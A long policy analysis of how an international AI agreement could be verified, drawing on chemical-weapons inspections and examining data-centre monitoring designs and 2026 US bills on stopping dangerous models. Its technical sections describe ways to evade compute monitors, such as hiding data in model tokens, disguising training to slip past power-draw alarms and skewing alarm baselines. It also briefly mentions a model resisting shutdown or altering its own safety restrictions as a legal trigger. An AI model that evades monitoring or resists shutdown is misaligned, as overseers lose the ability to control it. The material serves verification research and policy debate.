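The US Congress authorised the Iraq war in October 2002, before the UN inspectors (UNMOVIC) had inspected anything. The House of Commons voted on 18 March 2003, after the inspectors had reported several times, and still approved the war. Requiring legislatures to wait for inspectors' reports before voting is therefore sensible, but it is a weak safeguard. Britain's inquiry into the war did not publish its conclusions until 2016.

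### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 has stronger rules on short-notice inspections than UNSCOM had on intelligence. Its *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, but the member must give its reasons. The executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has 12 hours to stop the inspection. Stopping it requires the votes of three quarters of all council members, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. By contrast, Article X of the draft AI agreement allows a challenge inspection only by consensus.

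The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* annex sets the timetable for these inspections and bars citizens of either the accusing or the accused state from the inspection team.

| Stage | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Telling the host which site | At least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country |
| Recording vehicles that leave the site | Host starts within 12 hours of the team's arrival |
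| Taking the team to the site | Within 36 hours of arrival |
| Letting the team inside the perimeter | Within 108 hours of arrival |
| Inspecting | Up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |

A host could therefore have five days between the warning and the inspectors' entry. Chemical weapons leave residues that can survive a hasty clean-up, but training logs might not survive one. Inspectors watching the gate could spot chips, which have to leave by road, but not a copy of a model sent out by cable. An AI version of these rules would have to require the host to preserve its logs from the moment of notice.

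Managed access, also developed under the convention, lets a site hide secrets unrelated to compliance. Hosts can cover equipment, put away papers and log off computers. They can limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present, or let inspectors choose a few buildings at random instead of seeing all of them. If they refuse full access, they must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question some other way. Inspectors report how much access they got, and they are not allowed to keep irrelevant material. At a data centre, the host might cover the screens while inspectors count chips and check power meters.

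No state had requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have instead asked for special missions in Syria and elsewhere. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that states avoid challenging a violator with a powerful protector, and propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an AI inspection automatically. No government would then have to make the accusation, but whoever sets the trigger would have a lot of power.

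In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites after a chemical attack in Douma. One target was a research centre in Damascus that OPCW inspectors had visited the year before without seeing banned activity. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three countries should have requested an inspection instead. An inspection might not have found everything. In March 2026, after Syria's government fell, a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 undeclared sites might have been involved in the old regime's chemical weapons work, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

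### American limits on inspectors

The rules Congress passed in 1998 for inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention are a ready model for an AI treaty. Officials must first ask for the owner's consent, which the owner can refuse without giving a reason. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, a judge must issue an administrative warrant if the government shows that inspectors chose the site under the treaty's procedures. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

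Suppose an intercepted message led China to suspect that an American data centre was running an illegal training job. Under a similar law, the American government would have to ask a judge for a warrant and give the judge China's reasons. If China would not reveal enough to establish probable cause, the owner could keep the inspectors out. The stricter standard would protect the owner from a politically motivated accusation, but would also make it harder for the United States to prove its innocence to China.

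Under the US law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors generally cannot look at a company's finances, pricing, personnel files or research data unless the convention requires it. For AI, a research exemption could hide the evidence inspectors needed, so a law would have to name the training records they may see. The US law also bars chemical samples from leaving the country for analysis and lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The convention lets a state protect secrets but gives it no right to refuse an inspection altogether. If every party to an AI treaty gave its leader the power to refuse, challenge inspections would be voluntary.

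The protection for trade secrets is more useful. Under the U.S. Code, a company that loses trade secrets through an inspector's actions can sue the American government, which has waived its immunity from such claims. The company must give a year's notice before suing, during which officials seek a diplomatic remedy. Once it presents basic evidence that an inspector took or disclosed its information without permission, the government has to disprove the claim. The government can then try to recover the money abroad. It must generally impose sanctions for at least ten years on an inspector whose conduct led to liability, and for at least five years on a foreign government that knowingly helped.

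The U.S. Code also requires an annual report to Congress, in classified and unclassified form, that covers possible industrial espionage, misconduct by inspectors and companies' claims of lost secrets. An AI law could add the number of tips American agencies had passed to the inspectorate and the number that had proved wrong.

### What 99 compliance mechanisms can show

Andersson Sundén and colleagues counted clauses on satellites in a treaty database that belongs to the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. The database lists 99 compliance mechanisms from treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. They also used it to compare treaties under which states inspect each other with treaties that rely on an international organisation.

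| Finding | Treaties between two states | Treaties among more states |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms using an institution's inspectors | 4.9% | 47.4% |
| Clauses protecting national technical means | 10 | 0 |
| Bans on concealment | 7 | 0 |

States carried out the inspections themselves in 95% of the two-state cases. For thirteen years, about 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This arrangement becomes unmanageable if hundreds of pairs of states have to inspect each other. Inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as national inspectors did.

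The percentages are consistent with 18 of 38 mechanisms in the larger treaties and 3 of 61 in the two-state ones, so coding a few mechanisms differently could noticeably change the comparison. Several mechanisms can also come from the same treaty, which makes them weak evidence of separate choices.

More importantly, the figures describe what negotiators wrote. They do not measure how often inspectors used a power, whether they caught anyone, or how many violations they missed. Challenge inspections would appear in such a database even though nobody has ever requested one. UNSCOM's formal powers were among the strongest any inspectors have had, but nobody could learn about the antennas from a count of those powers. A better test would compare what inspectors reported with what investigators later found, which was possible in Iraq after 2003 and in Syria after its government fell.

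Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour a new AI inspectorate with continuous monitoring and occasional visits. This is a reasonable inference, since large treaties often use institutions, but the figures cannot show that an inspectorate would work better than direct inspections between the United States and China.

### An inspectorate for AI

Earlier inspectorates divided the work in different ways from the draft AI agreement:

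| | UNSCOM | IAEA | OPCW challenge inspection | Draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses inspectors? | Its chairman, often from experts lent by governments | The agency, though a state can reject individuals | Its head, excluding citizens of accuser and accused | A technical body whose head the council can recall |
| Who sees raw data? | UNSCOM, but the United States kept some intercepts | Staff who need it | The inspectors and secretariat | The American and Chinese governments receive everything |
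| Who judges the finding? | Security Council | Board of 35 governments | Executive council | Executive council, by consensus |

The inspectorate should employ its own staff, but paying them will be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that arms control inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW generally limits staff to seven years, which it says makes it harder to keep specialists, though it has begun rehiring some former inspectors. An AI inspectorate that could not pay its own experts would have to borrow them from governments or AI companies, which would repeat UNSCOM's weakness.

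Inspectors also need their own evidence to check tips against. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 IAEA tools and suggests a public database of AI companies' announcements, research papers, patents and shipments of computing equipment. Independent researchers could start one without any government's permission. Krawec considers compulsory inventories of data centre hardware much less feasible for now, because they would need an authority that does not exist. Public sources alone would rarely settle an accusation about a secret site, so inspectors under the treaty would need those inventories before they could rely much on tips.

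The draft agreement's handling of raw data would leave inspections open to being used as American intelligence used UNSCOM. Daley proposes a jointly run secretariat that would receive only specified records and let the inspected state check what it had collected, kept and disclosed. He calls this filterability. It would be safer to give the two governments only the secretariat's conclusions and let their experts examine disputed records on its premises, with the secretariat logging every search. The governments would object that they cannot judge a conclusion without the data. Letting their experts see the records during a dispute would meet most of that objection without giving either government a permanent archive of data on the other's AI industry.

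A government that sends inspectors a tip could keep its source secret, but it should have to state a location, what the inspectors would find there, and what result would disprove the claim.

It is harder to control who acts on a finding. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its obligations. Israel, which had prepared its attack well before the vote, started bombing the next day, as the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, called for restraint in the IAEA's *Statement on the Situation in Iran*. The United States joined nine days later. The board's resolution authorised neither attack, and Grossi said that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

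Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites since. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran said it could not discuss resuming inspections while it faced American threats of attack. Iran also cited the risk of disclosures, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear programme. The agency cannot verify what happened to a stock of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". They have good reason to want answers, but any state asked to admit AI inspectors will notice that the bombing began a day after a finding. The draft agreement would let a single government attack on "credible evidence", so it could give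 states the same reason to keep inspectors out. Requiring governments to wait for the inspectorate's published assessment before attacking, except in an emergency, would at least separate the inspectors from the attack.

The inspectorate would answer to member governments through a board that could question its head and cut its budget. An engineer whom it wrongly named would have no seat on the board, and courts usually cannot hear claims against international organisations because they have immunity. To get around this immunity, governments could use the American rule on trade secrets as a model. Each government would compensate people in its own country for harm that inspectors caused, then recover the money from the inspectorate.

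### When one party has no independent overseers

In China, no opposition-led legislative committee oversees the intelligence services, and no court can rule against them without the Communist Party's approval. The country's 2017 intelligence law requires the agencies to supervise themselves and allows people to report abuses, but the officials who receive those reports answer to the party. American courts and inspectors might therefore restrain the NSA's use of treaty data, but nobody outside the party could check how China's Ministry of State Security used its copy.

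Congress's controls protect Americans from their own government. Loosening them to offset any advantage China gains from having no independent overseers would not make Chinese agencies more honest. Checking China's compliance does not require such overseers either. The Soviet Union had none when it let Americans watch the gate of its missile factory at Votkinsk, and the Americans could still see what left. But they needed continued access, and the inspections ended in 2001 under the terms of the INF Treaty. When the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, no inspectors could settle the dispute, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

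Direct access does much less to protect the people named in the files. An American inspector at a Chinese data centre can count its chips but cannot find out whether the police used its staff records to question a critic. The treaty could reduce the harm by keeping names, messages and employment records out of the shared system. Chip counts, power readings and records of training runs would go to the inspectorate, and each country would investigate individuals under its own law.

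This would work reasonably well for a limit on chips but badly for a ban on research, where most of the evidence concerns people. China would have to trust American investigators to report an American researcher's violation, and the United States would have to trust Chinese investigators who have no independent oversight. A research ban would also give the Chinese authorities a treaty obligation to cite when they watched their own scientists. The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website offers whistleblowers protection, including asylum abroad, but this would help only the few scientists who managed to leave China.

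The parties could limit the first agreement to chips and large training runs, which inspectors can check without using personal files. Supporters of a research ban would reply that better algorithms could make such an agreement obsolete within a few years. If they are right, negotiators would have to either accept that risk or allow scientists to be monitored in a country where no independent body can stop the monitoring from being misused.

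## Technical limits on what monitors can see

Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre without learning much about anyone who uses them, but the count does not show what the chips are computing. To determine whether the chips are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one, a monitor needs records of the computation, which contain users' conversations and the developer's secrets. Researchers are designing equipment that would check these records and report only whether the computation follows the rules.

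### From record to verdict

Both *Verification for International AI Governance* and Baker and colleagues propose schemes of this kind, which rely on cryptographic commitments. These commitments use a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to make a second file with the same hash. A company that hands over the hash today has therefore committed itself to the file without showing it. If it produces the file a year later, anyone can recompute the hash and see whether the file has changed.

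*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 MIRI working paper by Cankaya, follows a single request through such a system. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a recipe.

1. **Record.** A device called a network tap copies the question on its way in and the answer on its way out, along with everything else on the cable.
2. **Commit.** The tap hashes the traffic in small groups and sends only the hashes to the monitor. The company receives the same hashes and checks that nothing else left the building.
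3. **Store.** The company keeps the original traffic and a list of what each part of it was.
4. **Sample.** Later the monitor picks some hashes at random. The company must feed the matching traffic into a sealed computer room.
5. **Recompute.** Computers in the room check the traffic against the hashes, then run the same model on the same question to see whether it gives the same answer.
6. **Report.** The computers apply the agreed rule, such as a ban on unapproved models, and release a pass or a fail.

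To check a conversation, the computers would repeat it, and the monitor would learn that it complied but not, for example, that the user wanted a recipe. To check a training run, the computers would repeat a few training steps.

*Verification for International AI Governance* proposes putting the sealed room in a neutral data centre that both governments build and guard, and where neither can see the other's data. Cankaya would put it inside the company's own building, so that confidential data never leaves. The room would hold at least three sets of computers, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and all three would have to agree before any answer was released.

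This duplication is necessary because neither government can trust a chip that the other has made. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a malicious circuit by changing a chip's chemical treatment, without adding any components. Cankaya writes that arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He therefore proposes that both sides inspect only simple parts, such as the fused glass fibres that copy a light signal. One precedent is CIVET, a system that analyses radiation from a nuclear warhead and gives inspectors only a yes or no answer.

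### Three hundred checks

Suppose a company records ten million segments of work in a month and 1% of them break the rule. A check of one random segment has a 99% chance of finding no violation. The chance that 300 such checks all find none is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the monitor catches at least one violation about 95% of the time. In general, if a share *p* of the segments break the rule, *n* random checks find at least one violation with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

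| Share of segments that break the rule | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.4% | 95.1% | 99.996% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 25.9% | 63.2% | 95.0% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

The formula does not depend on the total number of segments, so three hundred checks work as well on ten billion segments as on ten million. In this example, more than 99.99% of the records never enter the sealed room. This is much better than having an agency collect every record and promise not to look at them.

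Sampling records works well for detecting a large training run, because the run takes up much of a data centre for weeks. It is nearly useless for detecting one harmful conversation. A government that wanted to catch individual users would have to check far more records, so a sudden rise in the sampling rate would be a useful warning that the purpose of the monitoring had changed.

If a technical fault makes one in a thousand compliant segments fail, about a quarter of audits with 300 checks will produce at least one false alarm. Cankaya warns that treating every fault as a violation would soon wreck an agreement, while excusing every fault would help cheats. He wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of steps, each disclosing more, until they know whether the cause was error or malice. A record therefore stays private only if it passes, and the rules for handling failed checks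 need as much care as the equipment.

The 95% figure also assumes that a check detects any violation in the segment it examines, that the company cannot predict which segments the monitor will choose, and that the records are complete. If the company leaves the forbidden work out of the records, checking all ten million segments would not reveal that work.

### Looking for missing records

Monitors would have to tap every cable and use guards and sensors to stop anyone sending data by another route. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway that hashes the traffic and also erases places where a company could hide a message, such as the exact timing of each packet. They estimate that a company could still hide about a tenth of a bit in each token (a word or part of a word) of a model's answers. In the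 worst case, where the company controls every answer from a fully occupied data centre, 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Recomputing answers exactly, down to the rounding of each number, would prevent most of this leakage.

As a separate check, Baker and colleagues would use power meters to estimate the total work the chips did and compare it with the work in the records. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) says the advantage of a meter outside the chip is that it does not rely on any hardware or software the company controls. But the paper calls it an open question how tightly such readings can limit hidden work.

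Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a simpler alarm on one Nvidia H200 chip. He recorded the current the chip drew during permitted work and had software flag anything that looked different. The alarm caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among normal answers, usually within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, the test used a model that was tiny by current standards, and nobody adjusted the disguise to evade the alarm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), about one run in seven with the best disguise was still undetected after a day, but that disguise needed 93% more compute.

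Kimpson also weakened the alarm by adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of permitted work used to set its threshold. In one test, where training ran alongside normal service, the alarm then missed all the training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. It still caught undisguised training, so a simple test would not have exposed the problem. Whoever supervises the recording of permitted work therefore has a lot of influence over what the alarm can detect later.

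To check that a machine's memory holds nothing hidden, a monitor can also fill it with random data and then request pieces of that data back. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* estimates that this would take about 24 hours for one tray of Nvidia GB200 chips, or 43 minutes if the disks are excluded. A company would not tolerate the 24-hour check often.

### Prototypes and missing parts

| Part | Available in 2026 | Still missing |
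|---|---|---|
| Hashes | In everyday use | Agreement on how much traffic each one covers |
| Recording inside the chip | Confidential computing, which seals off a program and certifies what code it runs | Protection against the most capable state hackers |
| Recording on cables | Ordinary taps, used by stock exchanges and telephone companies | A tested tap that two rival governments can trust |
| Recomputation | Research prototypes | Secure servers, and attempts by outsiders to break them |
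| A sealed room both sides trust | Designs | The room itself |
| Checks for missing records | Small tests of power sensors and memory wipes | Tests on a whole data centre |

Some verification software is well advanced. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method that recomputes separate blocks of training or use and compares them with the record, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. In the method described in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), a trusted processor repeats a few random training steps and attaches a certificate to the finished model. Companies have been slower to offer such features. Leading Nvidia chips support confidential computing, but *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of four AI vendors offered it through their customer interface.

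In July 2025, *Verification for International AI Governance* suggested that focused work might produce equipment outside the chip in as little as several months. That work has not happened. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports that a review by Amodo rated server security, tap installation, and physical security and audits as not on track. Nobody had started attacking the recomputation system to find its weaknesses. Experts consulted for the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gave estimates for trustworthy hardware that ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. A treaty signed soon would have to begin with human inspectors and simple meters.

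### Who controls the equipment

Cankaya wants monitors to be able to change the screening software without replacing any hardware, because the rules will change and because better software could find old violations in stored records. He wants the taps to capture the text of questions and answers because monitors could use it to check almost any rule, from a list of approved models to a ban on covert influence campaigns. A computer can compare a model with a list, but deciding whether a conversation belongs to an influence campaign takes judgement, and he suggests that AI inspectors could do it. Monitors could also use the same inspectors to search the stored records for people planning a strike.

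The main protection is that the computers can reject any program not signed by both sides. This would stop China from adding a question about American trade secrets, but the two governments could still agree to add one about their own critics. An independent body in each country should therefore also have to sign.

Cankaya's design assumes, as a worst case, that each government works with all its companies against the other government. That is sensible for a treaty, but it means the system protects an American company's records from China and not from the NSA. It could even make them easier for the NSA to get. The company would have to keep its users' questions for as long as the agreement required, even if it would otherwise have deleted them, and an American agency could demand them under existing surveillance law. Deleting them early would reduce this danger but prevent the later searches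 that Cankaya wants.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the monitor asks enough questions. Twenty well-chosen questions can pick out one possibility from about a million, so the parties would need to limit both which questions anyone can ask and how many times they can ask them.

*Verification for International AI Governance* advises governments to keep parts of their model tests private, but then a company cannot read the program that examines its model. The paper proposes a second set of tests to show that the secret program does what its owner claims and nothing else, though these may never be perfect. Somebody outside the agency would still have to read the program itself, as with the NSA's classified benchmark.

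The equipment's design determines whether it could also disable chips. A glass splitter can only copy light. The gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues forwards every packet, so anyone who took control of it might be able to cut off a data centre. Hardware inside chips could go further by reporting the chips' location or blocking forbidden work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses proposals to require several parties' approval before a training run could start. No prototype exists, and nobody has settled who would hold the keys or what would happen if one party did not answer. If a missing answer blocked the run, a government could obstruct a foreign competitor by not responding.

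Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Leaving the off switch out of monitoring equipment would be safer still, because officials would have to order a company to stop, and the company could challenge the order. This would be slower in an emergency, but people guarding the site could cut the power.

Auditors would need to examine the equipment's design as well as its use, since even a published standard can contain a weakness, as Dual_EC did. They could publish the hash of the approved software and check that every site runs that version. They would also have to check the cables. About 100 American service providers already have taps for lawful police interception, and a treaty tap differs mainly in that it sends out hashes instead of messages. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) tested a useful addition, a log in which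 the system had to declare a report about a user before sending it to the AI provider. The user could read the report and the reason for it. A monitoring system could keep a similar log for companies and overseers, and notify users once doing so would no longer endanger an investigation.

### People as inspectors

An inspector who walks through a data centre may remember its layout or glance at a screen, even under managed access. Lawfare argues for using machines instead, because all parties can inspect every byte of a program's code but have no equivalent way to check a human inspector. It describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected a program together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation.

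Few people can read a monitoring machine's code, and inspecting the code does not prove that the chip running it works as claimed. A judge can ask a human inspector what she saw, who sent her and whether anyone told her to ignore something. To check a machine's finding, the judge would need experts on its software, chips and wiring, and most of those experts might work for the monitoring agency or the AI company. An overseer could make this easier by having engineers from outside both organizations repeat a few checks in front of a judge or legislators.

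Even with this equipment, people would have to inspect the wiring and investigate failed checks. It makes sense to let machines handle the routine samples and send people when a machine reports a failure. Cankaya's system also requires constant monitoring of who enters a data centre and which devices they touch, so technicians would lose some privacy while users gained it.

### Beyond the monitored data centre

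Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of chips for months. Taps cannot record activity at undiscovered sites. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, the remaining 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips, well below their own guess of about a million missing. Monitors also cannot see small clusters that the rules exempt, which become more dangerous as AI needs less compute.

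Monitors would also miss research that fits on a handful of chips and ideas shared in conversation. A tip from a spy can help only if it points to a monitored site, where the monitor could check the records for the hours in question without revealing the source. If the tip concerns a hidden warehouse, somebody still has to judge whether to believe it.

| Abuse | What the equipment can do | What the law must settle |
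|---|---|---|
| A rival government copies a company's model | Keep the raw records in the sealed room | Who pays if the secrets get out |
| Monitors read ordinary conversations | Release only a verdict on a small sample | Who may read a record after a failed check |
| Officials ask a new question | Reject unsigned software | Who must sign, and which questions nobody may ask |
| Officials single out a company | Choose samples at random | How often each company faces a check |
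| A domestic agency demands the stored records | Nothing | When it needs a warrant, and when the company must delete them |
| An agency follows researchers outside work | Nothing | What evidence it needs first |

Legislators should decide what monitoring equipment can record before anyone installs it, because that is the most reliable limit on what monitors can see. Cankaya argues that monitoring only totals, such as the share of a company's compute used for training, would miss too many violations. That is probably true for a treaty that regulates how people use AI. But to enforce a limit on large training runs, a government could start with chip counts and power sensors, which cannot capture anyone's conversations, and require a new vote before adding taps that record text.

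## Proposed laws for state monitoring of AI

Only Congress can give American officials clear legal power to stop a dangerous model, and it had not done so by early December 2026. The main proposals of the year are two House bills, a draft that Anthropic circulated privately, and outlines from Anthropic's chief executive and the Center for American Progress. They mostly deal with when the government may stop a model. Neither House bill limits what an intelligence agency may collect about a developer or its staff.

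### The proposals and their progress

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Trahan said the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos had persuaded her to work with Obernolte. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The largest developers would have to hire an outside evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department, who would report to it at least every six months. In an emergency, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's training, release or internal use. The bill was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

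Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives the same day. The bill would require companies earning at least $500 million a year from the most expensive AI systems to be able to shut those systems down, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after an incident. It was in committee in late August, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Lieu called for it again in September, IAPP reports. Both House bills will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

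In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on another bill, which Semafor called the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. They had not released the text. Cruz described it as covering biological and nuclear threats, which would leave out hacking, the danger that prompted the June order on screening.

Politico published Anthropic's draft bill on 16 October. It was last edited on 29 September, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the company had shared it with a few congressional offices to show how its June policy proposals might look as law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026)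 reports that after days of criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

Cimino said the draft left out some newer ideas from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, because the company was still working out whether they could become law. Amodei developed them in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause but wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

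The Center for American Progress wants safeguards for temporary restrictions (disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override) but has not drafted a bill. The safeguards would apply whichever law officials used to impose the restrictions, including export controls, and would cover models that anyone can download.

### The same questions for each proposal

A dash means that published summaries give no answer.

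| Question | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | Amodei's plan | Center for American Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | The government | The executive branch |
| On what standard? | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident has happened, such as a model resisting shutdown | Same amount of harm, foreseeable and imminent, from one of three causes | Risky training | Not specified |
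| How fast? | When the developer receives the order | When the Secretary orders it | After a court ruling | – | Not specified |
| Who can appeal? | Developer, to the department and later a court | Developer, to the Secretary and an appeals court | Developer contests the request in court | – | Those affected, through the courts |
| What is published? | Final orders and evaluators' reports, minus secrets | Nothing by the government | Developers' safety reports | – | Restrictions on models |
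| Who audits the agency? | Nobody named; Congress gets reports | Nobody named; Congress gets reports | – | – | Congress, through hearings and overrides |
| Are government projects covered? | Lawful federal activity is excluded | No, in practice | – | – | Not specified |
| When does the power end? | No end date; orders last 45 or 90 days | No end date | No end date known; halts last 45 days | – | Restrictions would be temporary |

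Neither House bill assigns an inspector general or independent board to check how officials use their power. The FRONTIER Act requires Congress's audit office to report every year on the market for evaluators, but not on the Secretary's orders. State attorneys general are a partial substitute. Those who sign up would receive incident reports and evaluators' reports, so they could notice if the federal government ignored a warning. They could also sue developers for breaking the reporting rules.

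Most government work falls outside both House bills. The FRONTIER Act excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, so the NSA's lawful use of a model would not be grounds for the Secretary to suspend it. The Kill Switch Act applies only to businesses that offer a system to others, so it would not cover a model built and used inside a government laboratory.

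The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it. This protects owners of small clusters from the gradual spread of monitoring. But if dangerous models come to need less compute, Congress would have to change the law to keep them covered.

The two House bills also set very different standards for intervening. An order under the FRONTIER Act requires a danger on the scale of a disaster. Under the Kill Switch Act, any "loss-of-control scenario" outside testing is enough, which includes a model changing its safety restrictions without permission. A coding assistant that did this once could qualify, even if it harmed nobody. The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so the order might suspend one account instead of the whole system. But the developer would have only 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and no reply within five days would count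 as a refusal.

### Civilian or security agency

The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would both assign monitoring to the Commerce Department, a civilian body. The Kill Switch Act would assign it to Homeland Security, which would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. In 2025, senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing by the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That department also runs the nuclear weapons laboratories.

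Some people want security agencies to do the monitoring because of their expertise, while others prefer a civilian regulator because agencies that both test and use AI models have a conflict of interest. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would divide the work between CAISI and the intelligence agencies. Congress would give CAISI at least $84 million a year. Intelligence agencies would study foreign AI development, protect American companies from threats, and develop ways to monitor computing without other countries' cooperation.

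This division makes sense, but putting a civilian department in charge doesn't guarantee restraint. The Commerce Department imposed the June export controls on Anthropic. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security before issuing an order, but would appoint that official and could ignore the advice. Neither House bill mentions the NSA, so its director could keep designating models under the June order.

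### Stop first or prove first

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would need a judge's order to stop a model, and would have to show an imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). The judge would have to consider how a halt would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

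The Chinese article *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (陈, 2026) points out that no publicly known AI accident has reached the draft's threshold for harm. This is a weak objection, because the power is meant to prevent a first disaster. But the risk could be hard to prove, because a judge would have no similar case to compare the evidence with.

Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved, since a court would at least have made officials explain the June export controls. Critics, however, fear that involving a judge could stop officials from acting on a real danger because they cannot prove it in time.

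Outside evaluators might help officials gather that proof. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would require them to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent danger within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act would also require evaluators to hold a licence, which they could lose if they were not independent of the AI industry, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to sell "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". A licence would make this less likely, but developers would still choose their own evaluator.

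### An invented case

None of these texts caps the size of a training run. Suppose a later law sets a cap of 10^27 FLOP and relies on the emergency procedure in one of these texts to enforce it. An intelligence agency then tells the Commerce Department that Northgate, a hypothetical company, is secretly training a model that will exceed the cap. The agency's evidence is an intercepted message and power readings from a data centre. Northgate replies that the chips there are being used to serve customers.

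The Kill Switch Act would probably not apply, because no incident has happened and nobody outside the company can use the model. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft could both apply, but they would work very differently.

Under the FRONTIER Act, breaking the cap would not be enough. The Secretary would also have to conclude that the run posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

1. **Day 0.** After a preliminary judgement, the Secretary issues a provisional order. It can come without warning if the danger is too urgent. Northgate must stop at once or risk a penalty of up to $10 million a day.
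2. **Day 3.** Four committees of Congress have the order and the reasons for it by now. The intelligence committees, which oversee the agency that made the report, are not on the list.
3. **Day 10.** This is Northgate's last chance to request a hearing before an official the Secretary may choose. The department must prove its case and show Northgate "all information on which the Secretary relied".
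4. **Day 40.** The Secretary must have ruled on the request.
5. **Day 45.** The provisional order ends unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed. Only now can Northgate ask a court to review the evidence, though it could bring a constitutional challenge earlier.

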